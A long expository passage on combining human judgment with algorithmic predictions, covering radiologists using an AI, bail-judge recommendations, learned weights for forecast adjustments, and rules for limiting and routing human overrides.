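The AI was a 2019 image classifier that used only the X-ray, so the clinical history was the radiologist's private information. That history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can change how an X-ray should be read. A cloudy patch on a lung is more likely to be pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough. Without a cough, the patch is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a stronger possibility.

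Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Those five had read the clinical histories, which gives the history a slight advantage over the AI on this measure. The findings held under several other standards.

Access to the history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the experts' verdicts. Access to the AI did not improve their accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did influence them, reducing the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. There was no average improvement because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did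 better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

Those losses must come from misuse, because extra information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

log-odds of final view = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds of own view

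If someone combines the two correctly, b and d both equal 1, and the AI's evidence counts only for what it adds to their own. The estimates were .26 for b and .88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. The model also fitted best if the radiologists were assumed to treat the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. These experienced professionals therefore showed the correlation neglect described earlier in theory.

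Underweighting alone would not have made the AI harmful. A radiologist who adjusts an estimate in the right direction, but by too little, still ends up with a better estimate than before. Counting shared evidence twice is more dangerous because it can move the estimate in the wrong direction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Suppose also that the AI normally gives a much higher figure when an X-ray looks this suspicious to a radiologist. Its 30% should then lower her estimate. But if she treats the AI as an independent second opinion, she will raise her estimate, because 30% is above the usual 10%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she ends at 67%.

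They calculate that someone who neglected the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction did move the radiologists further from the experts' verdicts. In another 25%, neglecting the overlap should have done no harm, and the AI's prediction helped the radiologists.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. For cloudy patches on the lungs, a radiologist should be involved in only about half of cases, even if a missed diagnosis is extremely harmful, and usually without seeing the AI's prediction. This advice is based on how the radiologists behaved in the experiment. About 48% of them improved with the AI, and the experiment did not test whether long practice or training would help the others improve too.

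### When an accurate judgment is costly to act on

Some of the radiologists could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain their mistakes. In other jobs, people may understand what a fact implies and still have a reason not to act on it.

Albright found evidence of this in Kentucky, where bail judges already received an algorithm's assessment of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state legislature passed a law recommending that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants made up 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32% of them without money bail, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). The algorithm still calculated risk the same way, so if a recommendation affects judges only by telling them about risk, this one should not have changed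 their decisions.

Lenient decisions became 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had apparently been using in only about 80% of cases, and this may explain part of the increase. Adjusting for it gives the estimate of 30–40% for borderline cases. Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had none of the algorithm's risk factors. Judges could tell without an algorithm that these people were low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

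Albright favours blame as the explanation. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. As in the biopsy example, the threshold for acting depends on how bad each error is compared with the other, but here what matters is how bad they are for the judge. Suppose misconduct by a released defendant is four times as bad for a judge as setting bail unnecessarily, so the judge sets bail when the risk is above 20%. A judge who learns something that lowers a defendant's risk from 35% to 25% will still set bail, so the private information doesn't change the decision. If a lenient recommendation makes misconduct half as bad for the judge, the threshold rises to 33% and the same fact does change the decision. But a fact that raises a defendant's risk from 15% to 25% would have led the judge to set bail before the recommendation,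 and now it doesn't. A recommendation can therefore lead judges to act on some private information while stopping them from acting on other information that is just as accurate.

Albright's comparison is good evidence that the law changed something other than the judges' predictions. It is weaker evidence that blame was the cause, since judges may have complied out of respect for the legislature or because the law changed their idea of what was fair.

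Elections can put pressure on judges to detain defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little. A judge's knowledge of defendants is unlikely to improve for just the few weeks before an election, so a change in incentives is the more natural explanation.

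### Which faults a better display can mend

In the demand experiment, telling people what the algorithm used made them average less blindly. The radiologists still counted evidence twice, even though Agarwal and colleagues had told them that the AI used only the X-ray, shown them its output for fifty example patients, and made them answer comprehension questions. The tasks probably explain the difference. The private feature in the demand experiment was a separate number, so people could add its effect to the forecast. A radiologist cannot subtract the part of the AI's prediction that rests on shadows she has already noticed, because the AI gives one figure for the whole condition.

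A hospital could instead hide the AI's prediction when the AI is uncertain, which would avoid many of the harmful cases. Radiologists would still have little to contribute in the cases where seeing the prediction helps them most. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists who saw its prediction did better than those who didn't, but the AI alone did better still.

Another proposal is to alter the AI's stated confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) notes that people often misuse accurate confidence figures. It uses data from thousands of interactions to model how people respond to AI advice, then uses that model to choose how to adjust the figures people see. Exaggerating the AI's confidence could compensate when people simply give its advice too little weight, but it would make double counting worse. In the invented example, if exaggeration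 brought the AI's evidence up to full weight, the radiologist would end at about 85%, when she should have gone below 60%. The method also relies on people continuing to misread the figures in the same way, which they may not do once they discover the figures were altered.

Warnings can help with cases unlike those the AI learned from. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested two interventions on tasks where some cases fall outside the range of the training data. Together, they brought people's predictions 49% closer to the best possible ones, and the benefit persisted when cases were only slightly outside the range. But in the demand experiment, information about the training data helped little. People may need to be told what the limits of the data mean for the prediction at hand.

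A display could also leave out the prediction and show selected facts. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that picks a few recorded features of each case for a person to consider. This might reduce double counting, since people can see which of the facts they already knew. But people may interpret the highlights differently. One hiring manager may take an application's highlights at face value, while another may wonder why the algorithm left out the rest. Guo and Spiess prove that highlights designed for suspicious readers can work arbitrarily badly for trusting ones, and they recommend designing for trusting readers.

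They tested this in a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home more than halved the loss compared with showing the same features every time. It also did better than showing all 43 available features, because some true facts mislead a reader more than they help. However, the readers were mathematical models, and the main version of the theory assumes they have no private information.

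Two equally accurate models often disagree about the same person, so one possible remedy is to show people how uncertain a score is. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether such disagreements affect admissions decisions at a selective US university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random, for each of 19,545 applications.

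When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers were largely insensitive to arbitrary differences between models. However, the margin of error allows for an effect of about one percentage point, which would mean a quarter more admissions in this group, where the admission rate was roughly 4%. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters that the score did not fully cover, and the university used the score to direct their attention, not to set a threshold.

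The officers saw a single score with no indication of its uncertainty, so the experiment does not test whether showing the uncertainty would help. It suggests only that doing so would have prevented little harm here. The result also cannot show that the officers used their private information well, because admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer. Someone who ignores a score avoids its arbitrary errors but also learns nothing from it.

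None of these displays addresses what a person risks by acting on a fact. A Kentucky judge who knew that a defendant was low-risk did not need a clearer probability. Adding a recommendation did change decisions, but it made it safer for judges to be lenient with every defendant it covered, including any they had good reason to treat differently.

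## Can people supply the fact and leave the weighing to the algorithm?

With an input channel, the overseer reports a fact or an estimate and the algorithm determines how much weight it gets, whereas even a better display leaves the weighing to the person reading it. For example, a demand planner who hears that a rival shop is closing enters the closure or an estimate of its effect, and the software calculates the new forecast.

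The idea comes from a distinction between collecting evidence and combining it. In a 1966 review, the psychologist Jack Sawyer argued that comparisons of experts and formulas should treat these as separate jobs, and that clinicians might contribute most by recording their observations in a form that a formula can combine. Einhorn's 1972 study of pathologists fits this view, since a formula combined the pathologists' ratings better than they did themselves.

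Meehl also mentioned "stop items", which outweigh everything else on a scale when they are present. A broken leg could be one, but most facts are less decisive, so the algorithm needs a way to find their weight.

### Asking for the adjustment

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong compare two things a company could ask a forecaster to provide. The first is a direct forecast of the outcome. The second is a private information adjustment, which is how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for information the person has but the algorithm does not use. Either answer then becomes an input to the algorithm.

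A model with two terms shows why the question matters. Let sales be P + V, where P follows from the data that the algorithm uses and V depends on the person's private information. Suppose the algorithm calculates P correctly. Someone who makes a direct forecast has to estimate both parts, and makes a random error in each:

direct forecast = P + V + error about P + error about V

The algorithm can subtract P from this answer, but the person's error in estimating P remains. Someone who reports only the adjustment never estimates P, so their answer is V plus their error in estimating V.

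The next table gives invented examples in which V has a standard deviation of 40 units and the algorithm gives each answer the best possible weight. The table shows the square root of the average squared error, which would be 40 units without any human input.

| Person's error about P | Person's error about V | Final error using the direct forecast | Final error using the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
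| 0 | 20 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 26.8 | 17.9 |
| 60 | 20 | 33.8 | 17.9 |
| 30 | 40 | 31.2 | 28.3 |

Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in their models. Asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions whenever people make random errors. The advantage is larger when people handle public data more randomly and smaller when they handle private information more randomly. It disappears for people who are perfectly consistent, because even if they weigh the public data badly, they make the same mistake every time and the algorithm can learn to correct it.

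Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. Neither group had a professional's experience, but the lens-model studies found that experts are inconsistent too, so the advantage should persist with expertise. To answer the question, people need to know what information the algorithm uses, or they will report facts that it already includes. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a related use of human judgment, telling apart cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish.

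### How much of a report to use

An adjustment still contains the error about V, so the algorithm should usually add only part of it. Suppose that the true adjustments vary around zero with variance τ², and that people's reports add independent noise with variance σ². The fraction of the report that gives the lowest expected squared error is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a reported +40 becomes +20. This reduction is needed because a large report is often large partly because its error has the same sign as the true value. If both variances are 900, ignoring the reports leaves an expected squared error of 900. Adding them in full also leaves 900, all of it from the noise. Adding half of each report leaves 450. Reports that seem worthless when a company takes them at face value can therefore be quite useful.

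Nobody knows τ² and σ² in advance, but past cases give the fraction directly. For each past report R, the company needs the correction C that would have been right, meaning actual sales minus the algorithm's forecast. The best weight is then the slope of a line through zero:

weight = (sum of R × C) / (sum of R²)

| Report (R) | Correction needed (C) | R × C | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| +40 | +25 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
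| +20 | +5 | 100 | 400 |
| −30 | −20 | 600 | 900 |
| +10 | +10 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | 1,800 | 3,000 |

The weight in this invented record is 1,800 ÷ 3,000, or 0.6, so the next report of +40 would raise the forecast by 24. Four cases are far too few in practice, because sales also change for reasons nobody reported.

The slope corrects for habitual overreaction as well as for noise. The manufacturers' planners typically raised forecasts twice as far as they should have, so a weight of one half would have corrected the typical adjustment.

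A company could instead ask people how sure they are, but *Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, warns that people tend to underestimate uncertainty and give ranges that are too narrow. Making them assign probabilities to extreme outcomes reduces this overconfidence. People also don't seem to learn the right weight through practice. In an experiment described in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people could use temperature data to adjust their forecasts, but they used it poorly and gave it no more weight over time.

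### Students and planners as inputs

*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) tested several ways of combining a person's knowledge with an algorithm's forecast. The figures below are from *COLLABORATIVE HUMAN-MACHINE LEARNING SYSTEM* (2025), a patent application that reproduces the study.

In the laboratory, 353 participants forecast 30 periods of a steadily growing series. The algorithm's forecasts included the exact trend but not the special events, each of which raised demand by 35 to 47 units. Before each event, participants learned from a message that it was coming and how large its effect might be. The table shows the error only for periods with an event. An error of 1 would equal the average error, in past data, of forecasting that each period would repeat the one before.

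| What the person supplies | What happens to it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast, after seeing the algorithm's | It becomes the final forecast | 0.38 |
| A forecast made alone | The algorithm averages it with its own | 0.43 |
| A forecast made alone | The algorithm corrects it by the person's average past error | 0.56 |
| An adjustment | The algorithm adds it in full | 0.49 |
| An adjustment | The algorithm learns its weight from past periods | 0.31 |
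| A yes-or-no flag that an event is coming | The algorithm estimates the event's effect | 0.31 |

The gain came from using past periods to learn how much weight to give people's adjustments. Adding the adjustments in full gave worse results than letting people change the forecast freely, possibly because the people who reported them had not seen the algorithm's forecast and could not tell what it already included.

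Brau and colleagues attribute this to people judging the strength of evidence better than its reliability. An event that would add 100 units but has only a 10% chance of happening should raise the forecast by 10 units, but someone who thinks mainly about the size of the effect will report a much larger number. This explanation is plausible for planners at work but fits the experiment less well, because the message left no doubt that the event would happen.

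The flag did as well as the number because the events were so alike that the algorithm could learn their usual effect. In a second experiment, demand was noisier and the events added from 35 to 95 units. The 95 participants adjusted forecasts freely, with an error of 0.89. Applying a learned weight to their adjustments would have cut the error to 0.47, and reducing each adjustment to a flag would have cut it to 0.60. The flag may have done worse partly because it counted every adjustment as an event, including any made in ordinary periods.

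Brau and colleagues then analysed nearly four million weekly forecasts that a large retailer's machine-learning system made in 2020. The system had an error of 1.02, and the planners' changes raised it to 1.04. When the researchers fed the same changes back in as inputs, with a separate calculation for each of ten reasons planners could give, the error fell to 0.96 with either method.

Planners' changes that made the forecasts less accurate as overrides could thus have improved them as inputs. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the planners. The equations that weighted their changes also rescaled the system's own forecast for each product and store, which could have improved accuracy even if the planners had known nothing. A fairer test would compare the result with a forecast rescaled in the same way but without the planners' changes.

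These methods seem uncommon. The study cites a survey of more than 240 firms in which 45% of respondents said forecasters adjust the algorithm's output directly, and 24% said they average the two forecasts.

### From a repeated reason to a recorded input

At the retailer, price discounts accounted for more than half of the planners' changes. Another fifth were for phantom inventory, which is stock that appears in the records but isn't in the shop. When planners made a change for either reason, flagging the reason gave more accurate forecasts than applying a learned weight to the planners' own numbers. With so many past cases, the algorithm could estimate the usual effect better than the planners could guess it each time.

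A reason can become part of the algorithm in stages. At first, planners explain each change in their own words. If the same explanation keeps coming up, the company adds a checkbox for it and records what happens to sales. Once there are enough cases, a statistician estimates how much the fact adds to the algorithm's existing inputs. A reason that only repeats an existing input should get a weight near zero, as many of the probation officers' reasons probably would have. Finally, the algorithm may get the fact straight from a database. The fact is then no longer private, and planners have to stop adjusting for it.

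That last stage can go wrong if planners ticked the box for only some discounts. Suppose a discount raises sales by 80 units for popular products and by 10 for the rest, and planners flag it only for the popular ones. The estimated effect of a flag will be 80, which is correct for the products they flag. If the company then applies that estimate automatically to every discount, forecasts for the other products will be 70 units too high. To avoid this, the company has to record every discount, including those where the planner saw no reason to change anything.

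Some facts can be used without anyone estimating how much they should count. The engineer who refused to let an agent delete old emails could mark the folder as evidence in a court case, and the company could program the agent never to delete a marked folder. The law already settles that for evidence, so the mark works as a stop item.

### Rare facts and facts without a field

A fact that occurs once in 2,000 cases will turn up about five times in 10,000 forecasts. If other causes make sales vary with a standard deviation of 50 units, five cases give an estimate of the fact's effect with a standard error of about 22 units. That is precise enough for a fact that cuts sales from 600 units to zero, but too imprecise for one that adds 20.

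Applying one general weight to every report can lead to worse decisions when a reported fact is decisive. Suppose the software expects a shop to sell 600 units, and the planner reports an adjustment of −600 because the shop has burned down. With a weight of one half, learned from ordinary reports, the company would still send the shop 300 units. The reporting channel needs a closure option that stops shipments, or the planner needs the power to override the software.

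For facts in between, a company can use evidence from similar cases. *Forecasting* (2020), a research review, reports studies in which people made better adjustments when they could see the outcomes of comparable past situations, or when they split the judgment into easier tasks. *JudgeCast* (2026) does both with a language model. The model gives each factor one of five labels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, then sets the size of the change using past cases with the same combination of labels. It measures those past changes relative to the level of the series they came from, so a rise of 10 on 100 can guide a forecast of 1,000. But when several factors are present and the forecast is wrong, the company can't tell from the outcome which factor caused the error.

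Other facts, such as a rumour or a customer's tone of voice, don't fit a field. People may handle some of these better than they handle numbers. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* also describes a 1998 experiment in which business students received true rumours, false rumours or no rumours about where a series was heading. They made good use of the true ones and soon recognised the false ones, although after a false rumour they briefly distrusted the next one. The students could check each rumour against what happened next, which a planner with a single rumour often cannot do.

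Language models could put such remarks into a form that a company can record. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an AI agent revise the software's forecast only through a restricted set of actions, each backed by evidence. This would at least record the reason for each revision, but the company would still have no track record from which to estimate how much weight to give a rumour that has occurred only once.

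### When people inflate their reports

A planner who reports +40 and sees the forecast rise by 20 may report +80 next time. If the planner doubles every figure from then on, an algorithm that fits its weight to past cases will eventually lower it from one half to one quarter, and +80 will raise the forecast by 20, as +40 did before. Until then, forecasts will move twice as far as they should. Exaggeration by a constant factor does no lasting damage, but a planner who notices the lower weight may raise the figures again.

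If everyone shares one weight, exaggeration also reduces the influence of honest colleagues. Suppose two planners have equally good information, each with an ideal weight of one half, and one starts doubling every report. The best shared weight is then 0.3. The honest planner's +40 now raises the forecast by only 12, while the other's +80 raises it by 24, so the honest planner has an incentive to exaggerate too. Separate weights would remove this incentive, but each planner would then need a long enough record.

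The retailer's planners did not know that anyone would reweight their changes, so the error of 0.96 comes from people with no reason to game the weights. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show how planners would behave if the company introduced the method. Planners' changes can also grow for reasons that aren't strategic. McKinley and colleagues found that planners react more strongly to an AI system's errors, so a weight that a company estimated under its old software may be too high after it switches to AI.

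A planner who only flags an event has no number to inflate, but can still flag a doubtful or trivial event. This is harder when others can check the event, as with a price cut. A company that wants numbers could score each report by how close it came to the correction that was needed, regardless of how the algorithm used it. Planners who care about that score would do best to report what they really expect.

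Scoring won't help much if planners gain more from a high forecast than from an accurate one. Planners who pad their forecasts to secure extra stock, as at the retailer in the four-company study, have a motive to inflate any report that the software discounts. They would have less reason to add spare stock to their forecasts if they were asked separately how much they want.

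## What limits on overriding keep out noise without keeping out facts?

An input channel suits facts that recur often enough for an algorithm to learn their weight. For other facts, someone needs the power to override the algorithm, and the organisation has to decide how far that power goes. Hoffman, Kahn and Li compared two extremes in hiring, letting managers choose freely and making them follow the test. Economists study the options between these extremes as a problem of delegation. A firm lets a manager decide because the manager knows more, but restricts the choice because the manager's aims differ from its own.

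### A budget for exceptions

*Selecting Applicants* (Frankel 2019) derives the best rule for a firm that must hire a fixed share of a large pool of applicants. The firm sees each applicant's test score. The manager also has a private signal of quality, such as an impression from an interview, and a bias B for or against each applicant. The firm wants to maximize the average quality Q of its hires, while the manager wants to maximize the average of Q + B. The firm cannot observe the signal or the bias and does not pay the manager by results. It can only restrict which sets of applicants the manager may hire.

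Under the best rule, the weakest person hired at each score has the same expected quality. Suppose the weakest hire among applicants who scored 80 has an expected quality of 6, while the weakest among those who scored 60 has 8. The firm would gain by hiring one fewer person at 80 and one more at 60, and it can repeat such swaps until the two are equal. To do this, it sets an acceptance rate for each score and lets the manager choose which applicants to hire.

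The firm should also discount the manager's enthusiasm. Let η be the variance in quality that the private signal reveals among applicants with the same score, and σ² the variance of the bias. In Frankel's main version, where all the quantities follow normal distributions, an applicant whom the manager values one unit more than another with the same score is better on average by only

η / (η + σ²)

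This has the same form as the fraction of a planner's report that a forecasting system should use. If bias varies as much as information does, the firm should believe half of the difference. With more bias or less information, the fraction falls, and the acceptance rate should depend more on the score and less on the manager.

In an invented case, scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and the firm hires half the applicants. Ten points of score correspond to one unit of expected quality. The manager's information and bias each have a standard deviation of one unit.

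| Score | Hiring rate if the manager chooses freely | Hiring rate under the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 24% | 8% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 76% | 92% |
| 80 | 92% | 99.8% |
| Average score of those hired | 73 | 75 |

The firm doesn't have to enforce this row by row. Frankel proves that it can get the same result with a single condition, in this case that the people hired have an average score of at least 75. The manager may still hire someone who scored 60, but that person is 15 points below the required average, so other hires have to make up the difference. One person who scored 90 would be enough, or three who scored 80. To hire them, the manager may have to pass over people they would rather have hired, and someone who scored 40 leaves more than twice as many points to make up. The manager will therefore save exceptions for the applicants they value most.

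This rule does not stop the manager from using the points to hire a cousin. It works on average because, in the model, when applicants have the same score, the ones the manager prefers tend to be better. Frankel notes that in the extreme case where the manager prefers the worse ones, the firm would do better to choose at random. The estimates for many bail judges look like this extreme case.

A firm rarely knows whether a particular manager is perceptive or biased. Frankel shows that a floor is still the best rule under some further conditions. Managers with a lot of private information or strong biases go down to the floor, while those with little of either choose to stay above it.

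The model assumes an unlimited number of cases. Frankel relaxed this assumption in examples with 12 to 96 applicants, a third of whom got the job. The floor still captured a large share of the possible gain, and it did better than separate acceptance rates for bands of scores. But an engineer deciding on a single deletion has no other decisions to balance it with.

The firm must also know how the applicant pool scores. If next year's applicants average 50, the top half will average only 66 and no manager could meet a floor of 75. Frankel suggests adjusting the floor to the scores that come in. Such a rule is also a problem when the cases are people with a claim to individual treatment. A bail judge might have to detain one defendant to make up for releasing another, which would be hard to defend in court.

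The model also fits broken-leg facts badly, since they are rarer and more decisive than the hunches it describes. A manager who learned several in one week would have to draw on the budget for each one. An organisation could exempt such facts from the budget if it had a way to recognise them.

### Asking for a reason

Having to give a reason can stop some bad overrides even if nobody checks it. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) tested three ways of getting people to make better use of a statistical forecast when foreseeable special events sometimes disturbed a regular series. The first required an explicit request to change the forecast, the second required a recorded reason, and the third asked for an adjustment instead of a new forecast. The first two improved accuracy. The third was less successful, which fits the finding by Brau and colleagues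 that adjustments help most when an algorithm learns how much weight to give them.

*Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) summarises results showing that people who had to give reasons made significantly fewer unnecessary adjustments but were just as likely to make useful ones. Just asking people whether they wanted to make an adjustment also reduced the unnecessary ones. That question requires no evidence, so people must have hardly cared about the changes it prevented.

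Requiring written reasons still lets through more deliberate noise, such as overrides that count the same fact twice. Federal probation officers had to justify discretionary overrides in writing, yet more than half of their reasons named something the score already measured. An officer who sincerely believes that a drug problem justifies an override can write that down, even though the score has already counted it.

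The officers' records suggest a stricter rule: a reason must name a checkable fact that is not already an input. Requiring a fact rules out a feeling that the score looks wrong. Fildes and Goodwin make the same distinction in forecasting, between a gut feeling about a forecast and the knowledge that it omits next month's promotion. Requiring that the fact be checkable rules out the theory about Jones and mother-figures, and requiring that it not already be an input rules out the drug problem. A high-risk man's recent stroke meets all three requirements. This rule is an inference from what officers wrote, and it still needs a trial.

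The officers also moved people up because their location monitors took extra staff time. That fact can be checked and isn't included in the score, but it has no bearing on the risk of arrest. Officers should therefore have to state on the form which outcome the fact changes, and decisions about staff time should be made separately.

To apply the rule, overseers need to see the algorithm's inputs and their recorded values next to the box where they enter a reason. Some facts will seem to repeat an input when they don't. If the recorded value is wrong, as it was when the child-welfare software returned zeros, the overseer should correct it and let the algorithm recalculate. Other inputs may be too coarse. If an input records only whether someone has a drug problem, an overdose last week is new information, and the reason should mention the overdose.

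A reason can pass this test and still justify only a small change, as with the borrower whose lost job raised the risk of default from 30% to 34%. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* reports two experiments in which people adjusted statistical forecasts for promotions. They had the average increase in sales from promotions, along with other details. The promotions were a good reason to change the forecast, but the details distracted people from the average, and they misinterpreted the information they had. When an organisation knows the usual effect of a fact, it can let the overseer report the fact and then set the size of the change itself, based on that effect.

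### Codes and closed lists

Banks have long recorded their reasons for overrides. A lender that uses credit scores sets a cutoff. Approving an applicant below it is a low-side override, and declining one above it is a high-side override. The OCC (1997), which supervises US national banks, instructed their managers in a bulletin to review reports on how their overrides performed. Its examiners had found that some banks used scoring models inconsistently and overrode them too often, and that others had information systems too poor to track the results.

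*Model Management Best Practices*, from FICO, which sells credit scores, recommends giving every override a reason code and eliminating vague codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous". It also recommends checking whether high-side overrides affect some groups more than others. The regulator is also concerned with fair lending. If two applicants have the same score and only one gets an exception, the bank should be able to explain why, whether or not the exception was profitable. FICO's advice shows what the industry considers good practice, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in lending.

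A closed list is stricter than codes because it permits overrides only on the grounds it contains. This makes overrides easy to check, but nobody can list in advance every fact that would justify one. An entry can also be too broad. The federal probation policy on sex offences was in effect a listed ground, and officers used it to put nearly everyone it covered into the highest level of supervision.

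For the agent that deletes old files, "a court case requires us to keep this folder" would be a good entry on the list, since it applies to few folders and is enough to justify keeping them. The list shouldn't include "the folder contains sensitive data", because an anxious engineer could say that of almost any folder. It also needs an entry for unforeseen facts, which should require the engineer to name the fact and say where someone can confirm it, so that the entry doesn't become another "miscellaneous" category.

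### Minimum sizes, second opinions and caps

Because large adjustments to sales forecasts are more reliable than small ones, a company might ban the small ones. Goodwin and colleagues tested this by having participants forecast demand for a product over 41 months, nine of which had promotions. A message board announced each promotion and gave the estimated effects of similar ones in the past. In seven of the months it carried rumours or colleagues' speculation, some of it contradictory. For one group, the software blocked adjustments below a minimum size, which the researchers had set to separate promotions from random variation. A second group was advised to adjust for promotions and otherwise leave the forecast alone, and a control group had neither the restriction nor the advice.

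Neither the ban nor the advice improved accuracy. The ban prevented some unnecessary adjustments, but it also discouraged useful ones and led people to make others too large, which damaged the forecasts. The advice encouraged better habits, but people often ignored it and found it less acceptable than the ban.

A minimum adjustment size can make forecasts worse. Suppose the smallest permitted adjustment is 20 units and a forecast is 8 units too low. A planner who leaves the forecast alone accepts an error of 8 units, while one who enters 20 to get past the rule makes it 12 units too high. The size of a change is also a poor measure of the evidence behind it. A price rise that reliably cuts sales by 3% is a better reason to adjust a forecast than a rumour that sales will double.

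Saving time might still justify a limit. Goodwin and colleagues mention a pharmaceutical company that spent 80 person-hours a month in meetings to agree on adjustments, which improved only 51.3% of its forecasts. A limit that halved the meeting time and left accuracy unchanged would save the company 40 person-hours a month.

Approval by a second person helps only if that person can tell real cues from false ones. In the worked example of an overseer who sees false cues in 5% of ordinary cases, 1,600 of the 6,500 overrides were based on a real cue and 4,900 on a false one. If a supervisor reviews every override and approves 95% of the 1,600, the supervisor must also reject at least two-thirds of the 4,900 for the approved overrides to do more good than harm.

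A supervisor who reads the same file and fears the same blame as the person requesting an override is unlikely to be selective enough about approving it. In the federal probation system, supervisors had to approve every override, and the overrides still made predictions worse. It would be better to send the request to someone who can confirm the fact behind it. When an engineer refuses a deletion because of a court case, for example, the company's lawyer is the right person to confirm the case, regardless of what her manager thinks of her judgment.

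More reviewers can also mean more noise. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence warn that when a forecast passes through several departments, more than one may adjust it for the same reason. A reviewer who could only accept or reject the first person's change would not duplicate it.

A cap limits how often people may override. BankersOnline, a trade website, repeats talk among lenders that examiners use a guideline of 10% for overrides of credit scores, but adds that the written examination procedures do not contain it. If the overseer in the worked example may make only 2,000 overrides instead of 6,500, the result depends on which ones the overseer gives up:

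| Overrides made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| All 6,500 | 87.4% |
| 2,000, with every real cue first | 91.1% |
| 2,000, chosen at random from the 6,500 | 89.2% |

A cap therefore reduces the harm that overseers with poor judgment do, but it improves on the algorithm only if overseers know which of their exceptions are strongest. The vending-machine experiment gives some support for this, since allowing only a few reductions per machine helped most when the workers were experienced.

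Unlike Frankel's floor, a cap counts every override equally, whether it moves someone just across the cutoff or reverses a very confident prediction. If the engineer has used up her refusals by the 28th of the month and the lawyer calls on the 29th, a hard cap would cause evidence to be destroyed. Exceeding the limit could instead trigger a review of her earlier refusals while the new one stays in force, much as the rumoured 10% limit would work for banks.

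### Sending people only the uncertain cases

An organisation can also restrict which cases reach a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026; first released in 2025) tested a system that lets an AI decide when it is confident and asks people about the rest. The task was to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true without using the internet, and the researchers calibrated its estimates. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

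Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. An AI that decides alone will be right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". It should therefore decide alone whenever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people assessed 30 statements each. When the AI's probability was .50, they were right 62% of the time, against 50% for the AI. But they did worse than the AI when its probability was below .33 or above .69. Agarwal and colleagues then tried several arrangements with new participants:

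| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People, always with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Deciding who handled which case mattered more than letting people see the AI's probability. People did badly on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They gave the AI's probability nearly the right weight, whereas the radiologists gave it far too little.

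Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to the older model's. Working alone with web access, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86.4% of the time. The best arrangement would still send about 14% of the statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Having people decide every case with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83%.

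Meehl's example shows the weakness of this approach. An equation with no term for broken legs gives Professor X a .90 probability of going to the movies even when his leg is broken. Under the limits from the experiment, the system would decide his case automatically, and nobody would ask the doctor. Calibration would not prevent this, because the figure is correct for people like him as a group.

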